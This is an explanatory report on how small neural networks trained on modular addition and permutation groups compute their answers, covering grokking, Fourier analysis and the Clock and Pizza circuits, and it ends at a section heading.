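# Circuits for modular arithmetic and group operations: general algorithms without search

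## The tasks, the networks and the mathematics they need

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number p, called the modulus, and keeping the remainder. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, p is 12 and 9 + 5 = 2. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure changes until the formula's outputs fit a set of examples. Researchers have trained small networks on part of a table of modular sums, or of products in other finite groups, and the trained networks often fill in the rest of the table without a mistake. These networks are small enough to study in detail, and in several cases researchers have used school trigonometry and some undergraduate algebra to write down the circuit, which is the computation that takes the network from input to answer.

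These networks produce the correct answer for every unseen pair, so from the outside they can appear to pursue a goal. Do they search for options that score well on some internal objective, as a learned optimizer would, or do they follow a fixed rule?

### A table with blanks

The best-known case has the modulus 113. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained a network on 30% (about 3,830) of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 and tested it on all the others, the held-out pairs. Random guessing would get one pair in 113 right. Because the table of pairs is finite, the test covers everything the network did not train on, which is rarely possible in machine learning. A claim about "every unseen pair" therefore covers only the held-out pairs in this one table.

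The network receives each element as an abstract symbol, and nothing about the symbol for 57 marks it as one more than 56. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), which used this setup, compared the task to solving a Sudoku. As a result, addition modulo 96 and multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo 97 are the same problem for a network, because their tables are identical once the symbols are renamed.

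Some held-out pairs are not entirely "unseen". Sums do not depend on order, so if (3, 50) is a training pair and (50, 3) is held out, the training set effectively contains the answer to both. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network which had only memorized its training pairs also got those pairs right in reverse order, but failed on the other held-out pairs.

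### The parts of the network

Each number is given to the network as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries that are all 0 except for a 1 in that number's place. Multiplying this vector by a matrix of weights picks out one column of the matrix, so this first step works as a lookup table. The column is the number's embedding, which represents the number in the rest of the computation. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, each embedding has 128 learned values.

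Their network is a transformer, the design behind current language models, with a single layer. Its input is three symbols, a, b and an equals sign, and it produces the answer at the equals sign. Attention carries information there from the other positions. Each of four attention heads computes weights for a and b, then adds up transformed versions of their embeddings in those proportions. The result passes into a hidden layer of 512 neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs, its preactivation, and applies a nonlinear function to get its activation. The function here is ReLU, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into 0. A last set of weights converts the 512 activations into 113 logits, one for each possible answer, and the prediction is the answer with the largest logit.

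Attention is optional for these tasks. He and colleagues work with a plainer network that fits on one line:

f(x, y) = Σₘ ξₘ · σ(⟨hₓ + h_y, θₘ⟩)

Here hₓ and h_y are the two embeddings (or the two one-hot vectors), θₘ holds the input weights of neuron m, the angle brackets denote the dot product, and σ is ReLU. ξₘ is a list of p output weights, by which neuron m raises or lowers each logit. For tables in which order matters, *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) uses separate embeddings for the left and right inputs.

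The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss used in training is, for each pair, minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. A network that spread its probability evenly over 113 answers would have a loss of about 4.7. Nanda and colleagues' trained network had a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ on held-out pairs, so on a typical pair the right answer's probability was about two parts in ten million below 1. If the 112 wrong answers shared that remainder equally, the right answer's logit would exceed each of the others by about 20.

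Each training step moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss on the training pairs. Weight decay also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In Nanda and colleagues' setup, it shrinks each weight by one part in a thousand per step, which in about 700 steps would halve a weight that received no other updates. They trained for 40,000 steps, so a weight stays large only if the updates that lower the loss keep restoring its size.

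### Grokking, seen from outside

Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that such networks can generalize long after they fit their training data. They trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Its accuracy on the training pairs was close to perfect before step 1,000, but its accuracy on held-out pairs barely moved until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. They called this grokking. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines grokking by the long delay, because high final accuracy is common, and warns against using the word for every late improvement in a learning curve.

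In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a network on 1,882 of the 9,409 pairs for addition modulo 97. Their baseline run fitted all its training pairs by step 1,000 and passed 99% accuracy on the held-out pairs at step 33,000. In between, held-out accuracy stayed at about 19.9%. They describe this as near chance, but chance with 97 answers is about 1%. The plateau more likely comes from memorization combined with symmetry. Their network adds the two embeddings together, so it must give (a, b) and (b, a) the same answer. With a fifth of the pairs in training, a network that had only memorized them would reach about 19.8% on the held-out pairs, by correctly answering those whose mirror images it had memorized.

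Grokking is also sensitive to the random starting point, the amount of weight decay and the share of the table used for training. When Manir and Rupa repeated the baseline from five different random starting points, four runs grokked, with delays between 20,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth had not grokked when they stopped at 400,000. Too little or too much weight decay prevented grokking. Nanda and colleagues saw no delay when they trained on 60% or more of the pairs, and no generalization within 40,000 steps when they trained on 10% or 20%. For permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that near the lower limit, at 25 to 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the typical time to generalization by 40 to 50%. On some tables, their network never generalized. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorized the training entries, even when they made up 95%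 of the table.

Whether weight decay is necessary depends on the set-up. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok addition without weight decay or some substitute. Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simplified setting in which the delay before generalisation appears without it.

The learning curve alone is weak evidence of what a network computes. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proved that the same late jump occurs in ridge regression, a classical method that fits a linear formula with a penalty on large weights, and that the right settings can lengthen or remove the delay. A linear formula has no hidden layer in which a clever algorithm could form. Learning what rule a grokked network uses, and what changed during the delay, requires looking at its weights.

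### Numbers as angles, and the Fourier transform

If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced equally around a circle, with the number a at the angle 2πa/113, adding b means turning b more steps. A sum above 112 lands on its remainder modulo 113 without any division, because subtracting 113 from a number changes its angle by exactly one full turn.

At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p on the circle, so each step from a to a + 1 covers k/p of a full turn. With k = 14 and p = 113, a step is about 44.6 degrees, and eight steps cover 112/113 of a turn, so 8 lands right beside 0. Because 113 is prime, every frequency from 1 to 112 gives each number its own position, and only the order around the circle changes. Frequencies k and 113 − k are mirror images, so 56 are distinct. A network can store each point as two coordinates, cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p).

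The discrete Fourier transform is a way to find out which of these frequencies a list of weights contains. Take a list w(0), w(1), …, w(p−1) with one weight for each number, for example the weights from the 113 possible inputs to a single neuron. For each frequency k, compute two sums over all t from 0 to p − 1:

A(k) = Σ w(t) cos(2πkt/p)

B(k) = Σ w(t) sin(2πkt/p)

The quantity √(A(k)² + B(k)²) measures how much of frequency k the list contains. The relative values of A(k) and B(k) give the phase, which is where along the list the wave peaks.

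With p = 5, the sums can be checked by hand for the list 1.00, −0.81, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81. At frequency 1, the cosine and sine sums are both 0, up to rounding. At frequency 2, the cosine sum is 2.5 and the sine sum is 0. The list is a pure wave of frequency 2, though this is hard to see from only five samples.

The Fourier transform loses no information. For an odd p, any list of p numbers is the sum of a constant and (p − 1)/2 waves, each with its own size and phase. With p = 113, the transform turns 113 weights into 1 + 2 × 56 = 113 new numbers, from which one can recover the weights exactly. Because any list can be written this way, a concentration on a few frequencies comes from the weights rather than the transform. Random weights would spread over all 56 frequencies, so if a trained network's weights use only a handful, that needs an explanation. For a quantity that depends on both inputs,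 such as a logit, researchers apply the transform along a and then along b.

### Permutations of three objects

Modular addition is an example of a group operation. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements to give an element of the set. The operation is associative, so (ab)c = a(bc). The set has an identity element, which leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, and every element has an inverse, which combines with it to give the identity. The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113, with 0 as the identity and 113 − a as the inverse of a. This group is cyclic because adding 1 repeatedly reaches every element.

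In other groups, the product depends on the order in which the elements are multiplied. A permutation is a rearrangement, and three objects in a row have six of them. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) write each permutation as the row it makes from 1 2 3: (2 1 3) swaps the first two places and (3 2 1) reverses the row. Multiplying two permutations means doing one after the other, starting with the one on the right. In (2 1 3)(3 2 1), the reversal comes first and gives 3 2 1, then the swap gives 2 3 1, so the product is (2 3 1). In the opposite order, the swap gives 2 1 3, then the reversal gives 3 1 2, so the product is (3 1 2).

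A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group. It contains the identity, the inverse of each of its members and the product of any two of them. The two permutations that keep the third object in place, (1 2 3) and (2 1 3), form a subgroup. So do (1 2 3), (2 3 1) and (3 1 2), which shift the whole row cyclically by zero, one or two places. Their multiplication table is the table for addition modulo 3 with the elements renamed.

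Most networks in the literature are trained on larger cases. Five objects have 120 permutations, which give a table of 14,400 products, and Chughtai and colleagues used 40% of these for training. The group of these permutations has 156 subgroups, while addition modulo a prime has only two, the identity alone and the whole group. A network trained on permutations can therefore use structure that is absent from sums modulo 113. The rival accounts of the permutation networks rest on representations and cosets, which are explained later with those networks.

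### Taking a network apart

The most direct method is to read the weights. These networks are small enough that one can multiply neighbouring matrices together, look at how each neuron affects each logit, and apply the Fourier transform to look for patterns. One can also run the network on every input in the table and record every activation.

A pattern suggests a formula, and the fraction of variance explained measures how well the formula fits. If y stands for the actual values (a neuron's activations on all pairs, say), ŷ for the formula's predictions and ȳ for the average of the actual values, the fraction is

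1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a formula no better than the average. Chughtai and colleagues found that two terms accounted for 84.8% of the variance in all 120 logits of a permutation network. Is the missing 15% noise, or a second mechanism that they had overlooked? The fraction can't settle that. They therefore replaced the logits with the two-term approximation, and the loss on held-out pairs fell by 70%, which makes noise the better guess.

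That replacement is an example of ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of a network to see what depends on it. Zero ablation sets the part's output to 0, while mean ablation sets it to its average, which removes only what varies with the input. Nanda and colleagues did both to the skip connection around the hidden layer, which adds the layer's input to its output. The loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ under zero ablation and to 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ under mean ablation, and accuracy did not change. These losses are three to four times the original, but still so close to 0 that they ignored the skip connection. Setting the attention heads to 0 raised the loss to 24.3, far worse than the 4.7 from guessing evenly among the possible answers. If a proposed circuit is correct, removing its essential parts should ruin the network's performance, and removing everything else should do little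 harm.

Even ablation results may fit more than one account. Stander and colleagues repeated the permutation experiment of Chughtai and colleagues with the same kind of network and the same group. In 126 of their 128 networks, deleting the neurons that did not fit their account left accuracy unchanged. But Chughtai and colleagues had also used ablations to support a different account, and Stander and colleagues argue that most of the earlier evidence fits both. They then tested specific predictions of their account by altering the networks. For example, they expected the networks to fail when they swapped the left and right embeddings, and accuracy fell from 99.99% to 1%.

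## Addition modulo 113 by rotation: the Clock circuit

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 places each number on several circles and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. They called this procedure Fourier multiplication. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) renamed it the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*, because hours add the same way on a clock face, and the name has stuck.

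### The calculation in four steps

Take one frequency k and write w for 2πk/113, so that the number a sits at the angle wa on the circle.

The network first looks up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) in its embedding. It doesn't have to compute them, because the embedding can store the 113 values of each wave. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) remark in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the first write-up of this work, that this step looks like the hard part but is very easy.

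Next, the network combines the two positions. School trigonometry gives the coordinates of the point reached by turning through wa and then through wb:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Every term on the right multiplies a function of a by a function of b. This is the main difficulty for a neural network, because a weight matrix can scale and add its inputs but can't multiply one by another. The attention heads and ReLU neurons together have to produce these products.

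The third step compares the result with every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The formula doesn't require another multiplication of inputs, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constant for a given answer c and can be ordinary weights in the last matrix. Geometrically, the formula turns the point back by c steps and measures how close it lands to the starting position. For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so the point lands exactly on the start and the cosine is 1. The cosine is smaller for every other answer.

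Finally, the network does this for several frequencies and adds the results, each with its own coefficient α:

logit(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

### Adding 3 and 6 modulo 7

With the modulus 7, one can follow every number by hand. The sum of 3 and 6 is 9, which leaves the remainder 2. At frequency 1, a step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. The lookup gives

cos(3w) = −0.901 and sin(3w) = 0.434

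cos(6w) = 0.623 and sin(6w) = −0.782

The two identities then give

cos(9w) = (−0.901)(0.623) − (0.434)(−0.782) = −0.223

sin(9w) = (0.434)(0.623) + (−0.901)(−0.782) = 0.975

The point (−0.223, 0.975) lies at about 102.9 degrees, two steps from the start, which is the position of the number 2. This gives the sum before any candidate answer enters the calculation.

To score the candidate 2, the last step multiplies by that candidate's fixed weights, which are also −0.223 and 0.975, and gets 0.050 + 0.950 = 1. The candidate 1 has the weights 0.623 and 0.782 and gets −0.139 + 0.762 = 0.623. Repeating the calculation for all seven candidates and for frequencies 2 and 3 gives the following logits, with every coefficient set to 1:

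| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer the highest logit, 1, against 0.623 for the candidates on either side. Different wrong candidates score high at different frequencies. Candidates 1 and 3, for example, score high at frequency 1 but low at frequency 3. Summing over all three frequencies gives the right answer a logit of 3 and every wrong answer −0.5.

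### Why one frequency is not enough for 113 answers

With 113 answers on the circle, the nearest wrong answers are 1/113 of a turn to either side of the right one. The cosine of that angle is 0.9985, so a single frequency with a coefficient of 1 leaves a margin, the gap between the right answer's logit and the largest wrong one, of about 0.0015. A different frequency gives the same margin because it changes only which answers are neighbours.

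A margin of 0.0015 is enough to get every sum right, but the loss is high because rival answers receive almost as much probability as the right one. To match the trained network's loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, a single wave would need a coefficient of about 10,300. That would require very large weights, which weight decay penalizes.

Adding frequencies is much cheaper. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with frequencies that their network uses. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.990, so the two contributions nearly cancel. An answer that is off by 16 scores well at both (0.99 and 0.96) but gets −0.65 at frequency 52. (The paper prints −0.56, apparently with the digits swapped.)

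With a coefficient of 1 on each wave, the margin is 0.0015 for frequency 14 alone, 0.045 for 14 and 35, 0.53 for 14, 35 and 52, and 2.4 for all five of the network's frequencies. With all five, a coefficient of about 7 on each wave would be enough to match the network's loss.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the number of frequencies needed for a good margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, if the frequencies are picked at random. For 113 answers, their bound implies that six random frequencies give at least a 90% chance of a margin above 0.6. They also counted the frequencies in networks trained on moduli of very different sizes, and the counts closely followed a logarithmic curve. Networks with a single frequency were rare and appeared only at the edge of the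 range of training settings they tried.

The bound explains why a handful of frequencies is enough, but not why trained networks use only a handful, since using all 56 would separate the answers even better, as using all three does for the modulus 7. McCracken and colleagues found that simpler networks with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer use every frequency, and that adding a trained embedding or another layer sharply reduces the number. They say they don't know why.

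### Waves in the weights

The four steps describe what a network could do. To find out what their network did, Nanda and colleagues first applied the Fourier transform to its embedding. Only six of the 56 frequencies were not negligible in size. Five of those six are called the key frequencies because only they have a noticeable effect later in the network: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The same few frequencies appear in later parts of the network. The first head's attention to a varies with the inputs at frequency 35, and the first hidden neuron's activation varies at frequency 42. The Fourier transform of the logits over both inputs has 12,769 components, of which only 20 are large. These are the products cos·cos, cos·sin, sin·cos and sin·sin at each of the five key frequencies, which also appear in the identities for cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).

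This much periodicity would be a strange accident, but it shows only that the network works with waves. The stronger evidence comes from the matrix that converts hidden activations into logits. It has 113 rows, one for each answer, and 512 columns, one for each neuron. (Strictly, it is the product of two weight matrices and leaves out the skip connection.) If the Clock account is right, an answer c should meet the hidden layer only through the ten numbers cos(wₖc) and sin(wₖc), two for each key frequency. So the matrix should have the form

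W ≈ Σₖ [cos(wₖc) · uₖ + sin(wₖc) · vₖ]

where each uₖ and vₖ is a list of 512 weights, one for each neuron. Nanda and colleagues fitted this form to the actual matrix. What was left over had less than 0.55% of the matrix's size, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the language of linear algebra, the matrix has a rank of about 10: it takes ten weighted sums of the 512 activations and discards everything else about them.

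Those ten sums should then be the coordinates of a + b on the five circles. They ran every pair of inputs through the network and computed each sum. For the one that feeds the cosine at frequency 14, the main terms were

44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)

The trigonometric identity requires two coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and their sizes differ by about 2%. A single multiple of cos(w(a + b)) explains 93.2% of the variance of that sum. The sine at frequency 52 fits best, at 98.2%, and the other eight fall between these two values.

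This result shows that the network encodes the total before it uses any candidate answer. The ten sums depend only on a and b, and they encode the total as one point on each of five circles. The candidates enter afterwards, as rows of fixed weights in the last matrix. All 113 rows act on the same hidden activations in a single multiplication, and one candidate's score does not affect the hidden layer or any other candidate's score. The network therefore does not test the candidates one at a time. A later section discusses whether scoring them all at once still counts as a kind of search.

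The logits fit the final formula. There are 113³ of them, or about 1.44 million, across all input pairs and possible answers. Nanda and colleagues approximated them with five coefficients, one for each wave cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), and explained 95% of their variance.

Most single neurons also have a simple description. The group modeled each neuron's activation as a combination of a constant, waves in a and in b, and products of two such waves, all at one key frequency. This model explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%). The neurons therefore form five clusters, one for each key frequency, and each cluster's output weights contain little besides the sine and cosine of its own frequency. The cluster for frequency 14 has 44 neurons.

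### Cutting away everything else

Nanda and colleagues then tested the account with ablations:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions of the hidden layer | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) parts of the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
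| Replace the logits with five fitted waves | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Most of the reductions improved the network, so the unexplained 5% of the logits doesn't help and is slightly harmful. The improvement is small. Accuracy was already perfect, and cutting the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ corresponds to raising the typical margin by only about 1.6. The five waves were fitted to all pairs, including the held-out ones, but the fit could hardly have supplied the held-out answers, because five numbers can't store thousands of answers.

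The last row shows that without the ten directions, the loss is worse than the 4.7 from giving all 113 answers equal probability, so the network can't get the sum from the other directions of the hidden layer. Together with the result of keeping only those ten, this is strong evidence that they carry the whole answer. Removing any single key frequency from the logits also raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did not raise it.

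These tests are stronger evidence about what reaches the output than about how it got there. A different circuit that delivered the same ten sums to the last matrix would also pass the tests on the logits and on the ten directions.

The result held in four more networks of the same design, trained from other random starting points. Each had three or four key frequencies. The frequencies seem arbitrary, since only 31, 42 and 52 occurred in more than one of the five networks. Removing the key frequencies raised the four additional networks' losses to between 6.5 and 11, while removing only the other frequencies lowered their losses, as in the first network.

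Nanda and colleagues then varied the share of pairs used for training, the modulus, the number of layers and the regularization method. They report that every network that generalized after training with weight decay used some version of the algorithm. The evidence is weaker for a network trained on 80% of the pairs than for the main network. They found two key frequencies in it, and the Clock formula explained only 63.9% of the variance of its logits.

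Instead of weight decay, they also trained some networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. These networks had up to nine key frequencies, and their embeddings were not concentrated on a few waves. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) applied the same architecture and training settings to multiplication modulo 113. After putting the numbers in a suitable order, Nguyen found the same kind of circuit, with four key frequencies.

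### Where the products come from

The lookup is easy and the readout is a matrix multiplication, but the ten sums between them contain products such as cos(wa) cos(wb). The account so far does not explain which part of the network computes these products.

Attention is the obvious candidate, because a head multiplies the weight it gives to an input by the information it takes from that input. Zhong and colleagues describe this ability as crucial to the Clock. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, the equals sign gives at most 0.4% of its attention to itself, so if a head gives the weight A to a, it gives almost exactly 1 − A to b. Write V(a) and V(b) for the transformed embeddings that the head passes on. Its output is

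A · V(a) + (1 − A) · V(b) = ½(V(a) + V(b)) + (A − ½)(V(a) − V(b))

The first part on the right is plain addition. The second part is a product, and it is useful if A varies with the inputs in the right way. Nanda and colleagues found that it does. In every head, A is close to

½ + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

at a single frequency, a formula that explains 98 to 99% of its variance. The softmax that produces A normally bends such a wave out of shape. Here it behaves almost like a straight line, and replacing it with a real straight line lowered the loss slightly, to 2.1 × 10⁻⁷.

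Now suppose, for simplicity, that β is 0 and that one component of V(a) is sin(wa). Multiplying out the second part gives

α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))(sin(wa) − sin(wb)) = α[½ sin(2wa) + ½ sin(2wb) − sin(w(a + b))]

The last term is one of the two coordinates that the Clock requires. The other terms are by-products that later weights have to cancel. The head can produce only part of the other coordinate, the cosine. If V(a) also contains cos(wa), the head produces cos(wa) cos(wb), but it cannot produce the matching sin(wa) sin(wb).

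Only two of the four heads do this, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two both follow frequency 42, but their attention varies in almost exactly opposite ways, so when one gives 70% of its attention to a, the other gives 30%. Because they pass on nearly the same information, their varying parts cancel and their outputs add up to V(a) + V(b). Together they amplify the waves of all five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues guess that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that these heads make up for it.

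Attention therefore contributes almost no products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42, so the hidden neurons must create them. Yet the ten sums fit the trigonometric identities about as well at 41 and 42 as at 35 and 52, and frequency 42 has the largest coefficients. So attention can't be the main multiplier in this network, even though it has that role in the usual description of the Clock.

ReLU is an odd tool for multiplying, since it only replaces negative numbers with 0. Nanda and Lieberum write that they found its use here very surprising. A neuron with the preactivation 0.5 + cos(wa) + cos(wb) shows how it can work. If both cosines are 1, the neuron outputs 2.5. If both are −1, it outputs 0. If one is 1 and the other −1, it outputs 0.5, whichever way round they are. If the output were one function of a plus another function of b, the two cases with matching signs would have the same total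 as the two cases with opposite signs. Their totals are 2.5 and 1. The output must therefore contain a term that depends on both inputs jointly, positive when the signs match and negative when they don't, as the product of the two cosines is. Nanda and Lieberum give the approximation

ReLU(0.5 + cos(wa) + cos(wb)) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695 cos(wa) + 0.695 cos(wb) + 0.43 cos(wa) cos(wb)

A real neuron is messier. They describe the first neuron of the hidden layer, at frequency 42, by a formula that explains more than 90% of its variance. With its products rewritten in terms of a + b and a − b, it reads

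109 − 39(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) − 76(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) + 36 sin(w(a + b)) − 24 cos(w(a + b)) + 14 cos(w(a − b))

The terms in a + b are the useful ones, but the plain waves in a and in b are larger. The term in a − b is not part of the Clock algorithm. No single neuron computes a coordinate of the sum. Clean coordinates appear only in the ten weighted sums over many neurons, where the unwanted terms largely cancel.

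Nanda and colleagues showed that the hidden layer receives waves and that its output contains products in the right proportions, but they did not derive the products from the waves. Nanda and Lieberum call the details of the multiplication "highly convoluted". The main criticism in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) is that the earlier work described what enters and leaves the hidden layer but treated the layer itself as a black box. Running all 12,769 pairs can check such a description, but it doesn't explain why the neurons' outputs should add up correctly. McCracken and colleagues likewise say the original work left unexplained how ReLU neurons produce the products. The explanation found since then depends on how the neurons' waves are shifted relative to one another, and this report covers it later, with the arithmetic of ordinary neurons.

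Nanda and Lieberum also report two smaller puzzles, with no firm explanation for either. The embedding contains a sixth frequency, 31, that none of the neuron clusters uses. And some of the neurons outside the five clusters are positive for every pair of inputs, so ReLU never changes them and a matrix could replace anything they contribute. In a later review of the work, Nanda was proud of it but conceded that some details of even this small model were not fully understood.

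The gap in the middle also matters for the circuit's name. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the preactivations of networks with trained attention, which were thought to use the Clock. They found the same arrangement as in networks with fixed attention, which Zhong and colleagues had said use a different circuit, the Pizza.

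## Addition modulo 59 by averaging: the Pizza circuit

Zhong and colleagues set every attention weight in a transformer to the same constant. This disabled the one part of the model that can multiply its inputs directly, so each head could only add the transformed embeddings of a and b. They trained such networks, and others with ordinary attention, on 80% of the 3,481 pairs for addition modulo 59, and most runs reached 100% accuracy on the remaining pairs. The constant-attention network they studied most closely places the numbers on circles, as the Clock does, but then works with points inside each circle. They named this circuit the Pizza.

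### Average, double, compare

At frequency k, a and b sit on the circle at the angles wa and wb, where w is now 2πk/59. The attention heads add the two points, and half of that sum is the midpoint between them. School trigonometry gives its coordinates:

(cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

(sin(wa) + sin(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · sin(w(a + b)/2)

The midpoint lies at a distance of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre, in the direction w(a + b)/2 if the cosine is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. All pairs with the same sum modulo 59 therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. There are 59 such lines, one for each answer, and the points closer to one line than to any other form two thin slices that meet at the centre, like slices of pizza.

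To find the right line, the network has to ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. Doubling the angle does this, because two opposite directions differ by half a turn, which becomes a full turn. Doubling also changes w(a + b)/2 into w(a + b), so the result is the point

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · (cos(w(a + b)), sin(w(a + b)))

ReLU neurons can approximately double an angle, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Both are 1 at 0 degrees, 0 at 45 degrees and −1 at 90 degrees, and they never differ by more than 0.17. An absolute value takes two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For a midpoint (x, y), |x| − |y| approximates the first coordinate of the point at twice the angle, and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 approximates the second.

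The comparison with each answer c then works as in the Clock and gives

logit(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The network adds up such logits over several frequencies.

For example, for 3 + 6 modulo 7 at frequency 1, the midpoint of the two numbers' positions is (−0.139, −0.174), which lies at 231.4 degrees and only 0.22 from the centre. Doubling that angle gives 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2. The formulas with absolute values give (−0.035, 0.196), at 100.2 degrees, which is still much closer to 2 than to any other answer.

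With 59 answers, neighbouring answers are only 6.1 degrees apart, and this shortcut can miss the direction by 3.2 degrees, just over half the gap. Trained networks do better by using more neurons. Zhong and colleagues analysed a related network without attention, which adds the two embeddings and passes the sum through two hidden layers. Removing the second layer's ReLU left the accuracy at 100% and slightly lowered the loss. In the first layer, 44 neurons served one of the circles. Each took a different mixture of the midpoint's two coordinates, and a weighted sum of their activations closely followed a single wave at twice the angle.

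The Clock needs products such as cos(wa) cos(wb), but an absolute value is enough for the Pizza. Addition merges the Pizza's inputs into one point whose direction depends on a + b before any neuron acts, so the neurons only have to double an angle.

The drawback is the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is unrelated to the correct answer. Zhong and colleagues proved that no choice of weights before the ReLU can avoid it, because any weighted sum of cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) that uses the same weights for a and b equals cos(w(a − b)/2) times a function of a + b.

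### Pairs on opposite sides of the circle

On a clock face, 3 is opposite 9 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, but 3 + 9 is 0 modulo 12 and 2 + 8 is 10, so a Pizza circuit that uses only this circle can't distinguish them. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are nearly so, and their midpoints are so close to the centre that small errors can change the answer.

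Several circles help because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not on another. The constant-attention network used the frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The table gives the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| at each of them, and the margin that results if all three have a coefficient of 1:

| a − b | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.06 |
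| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.07 |

When a − b is 26, frequency 17 contributes almost nothing, but the other two frequencies still give the right answer the highest logit. The margin is only about a fifteenth of what it is when a = b.

Zhong and colleagues found a second repair, which they call accompanying pizzas. Each of the three circles has a companion with twice its frequency. On the companion circle, the midpoint of a and b is

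cos(w(a − b)) · (cos(w(a + b)), sin(w(a + b)))

This point's angle is already correct and needs no doubling. The network compares the point with the answer c and flips the sign, which gives −cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)). If a and b are nearly opposite on the main circle, w(a − b) is close to half a turn and the factor −cos(w(a − b)) is close to 1. The companion therefore supports the right answer most strongly where the main circle's support is weakest. It counts against the right answer when a and b are close together, but the main circle's support is strongest there. With a coefficient of 0.42 on the companion, the combined factor would stay between 0.42 and 0.72, while the main circle's factor alone ranges from almost 0 to 1.

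Removing the companions from Zhong and colleagues' fully trained network lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. Early in another training run, removing one companion lowered it from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that companions form early to compensate for weaknesses in the main circles and that weight decay later prunes them. Yip and colleagues, who also trained constant-attention networks, give the companions a larger role. They found that the logits of supposed Pizza networks are closer to the Clock formula than to the Pizza formula, and they attribute this to the waves at twice each key frequency, which even out the factor.

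### Testing one circle at a time

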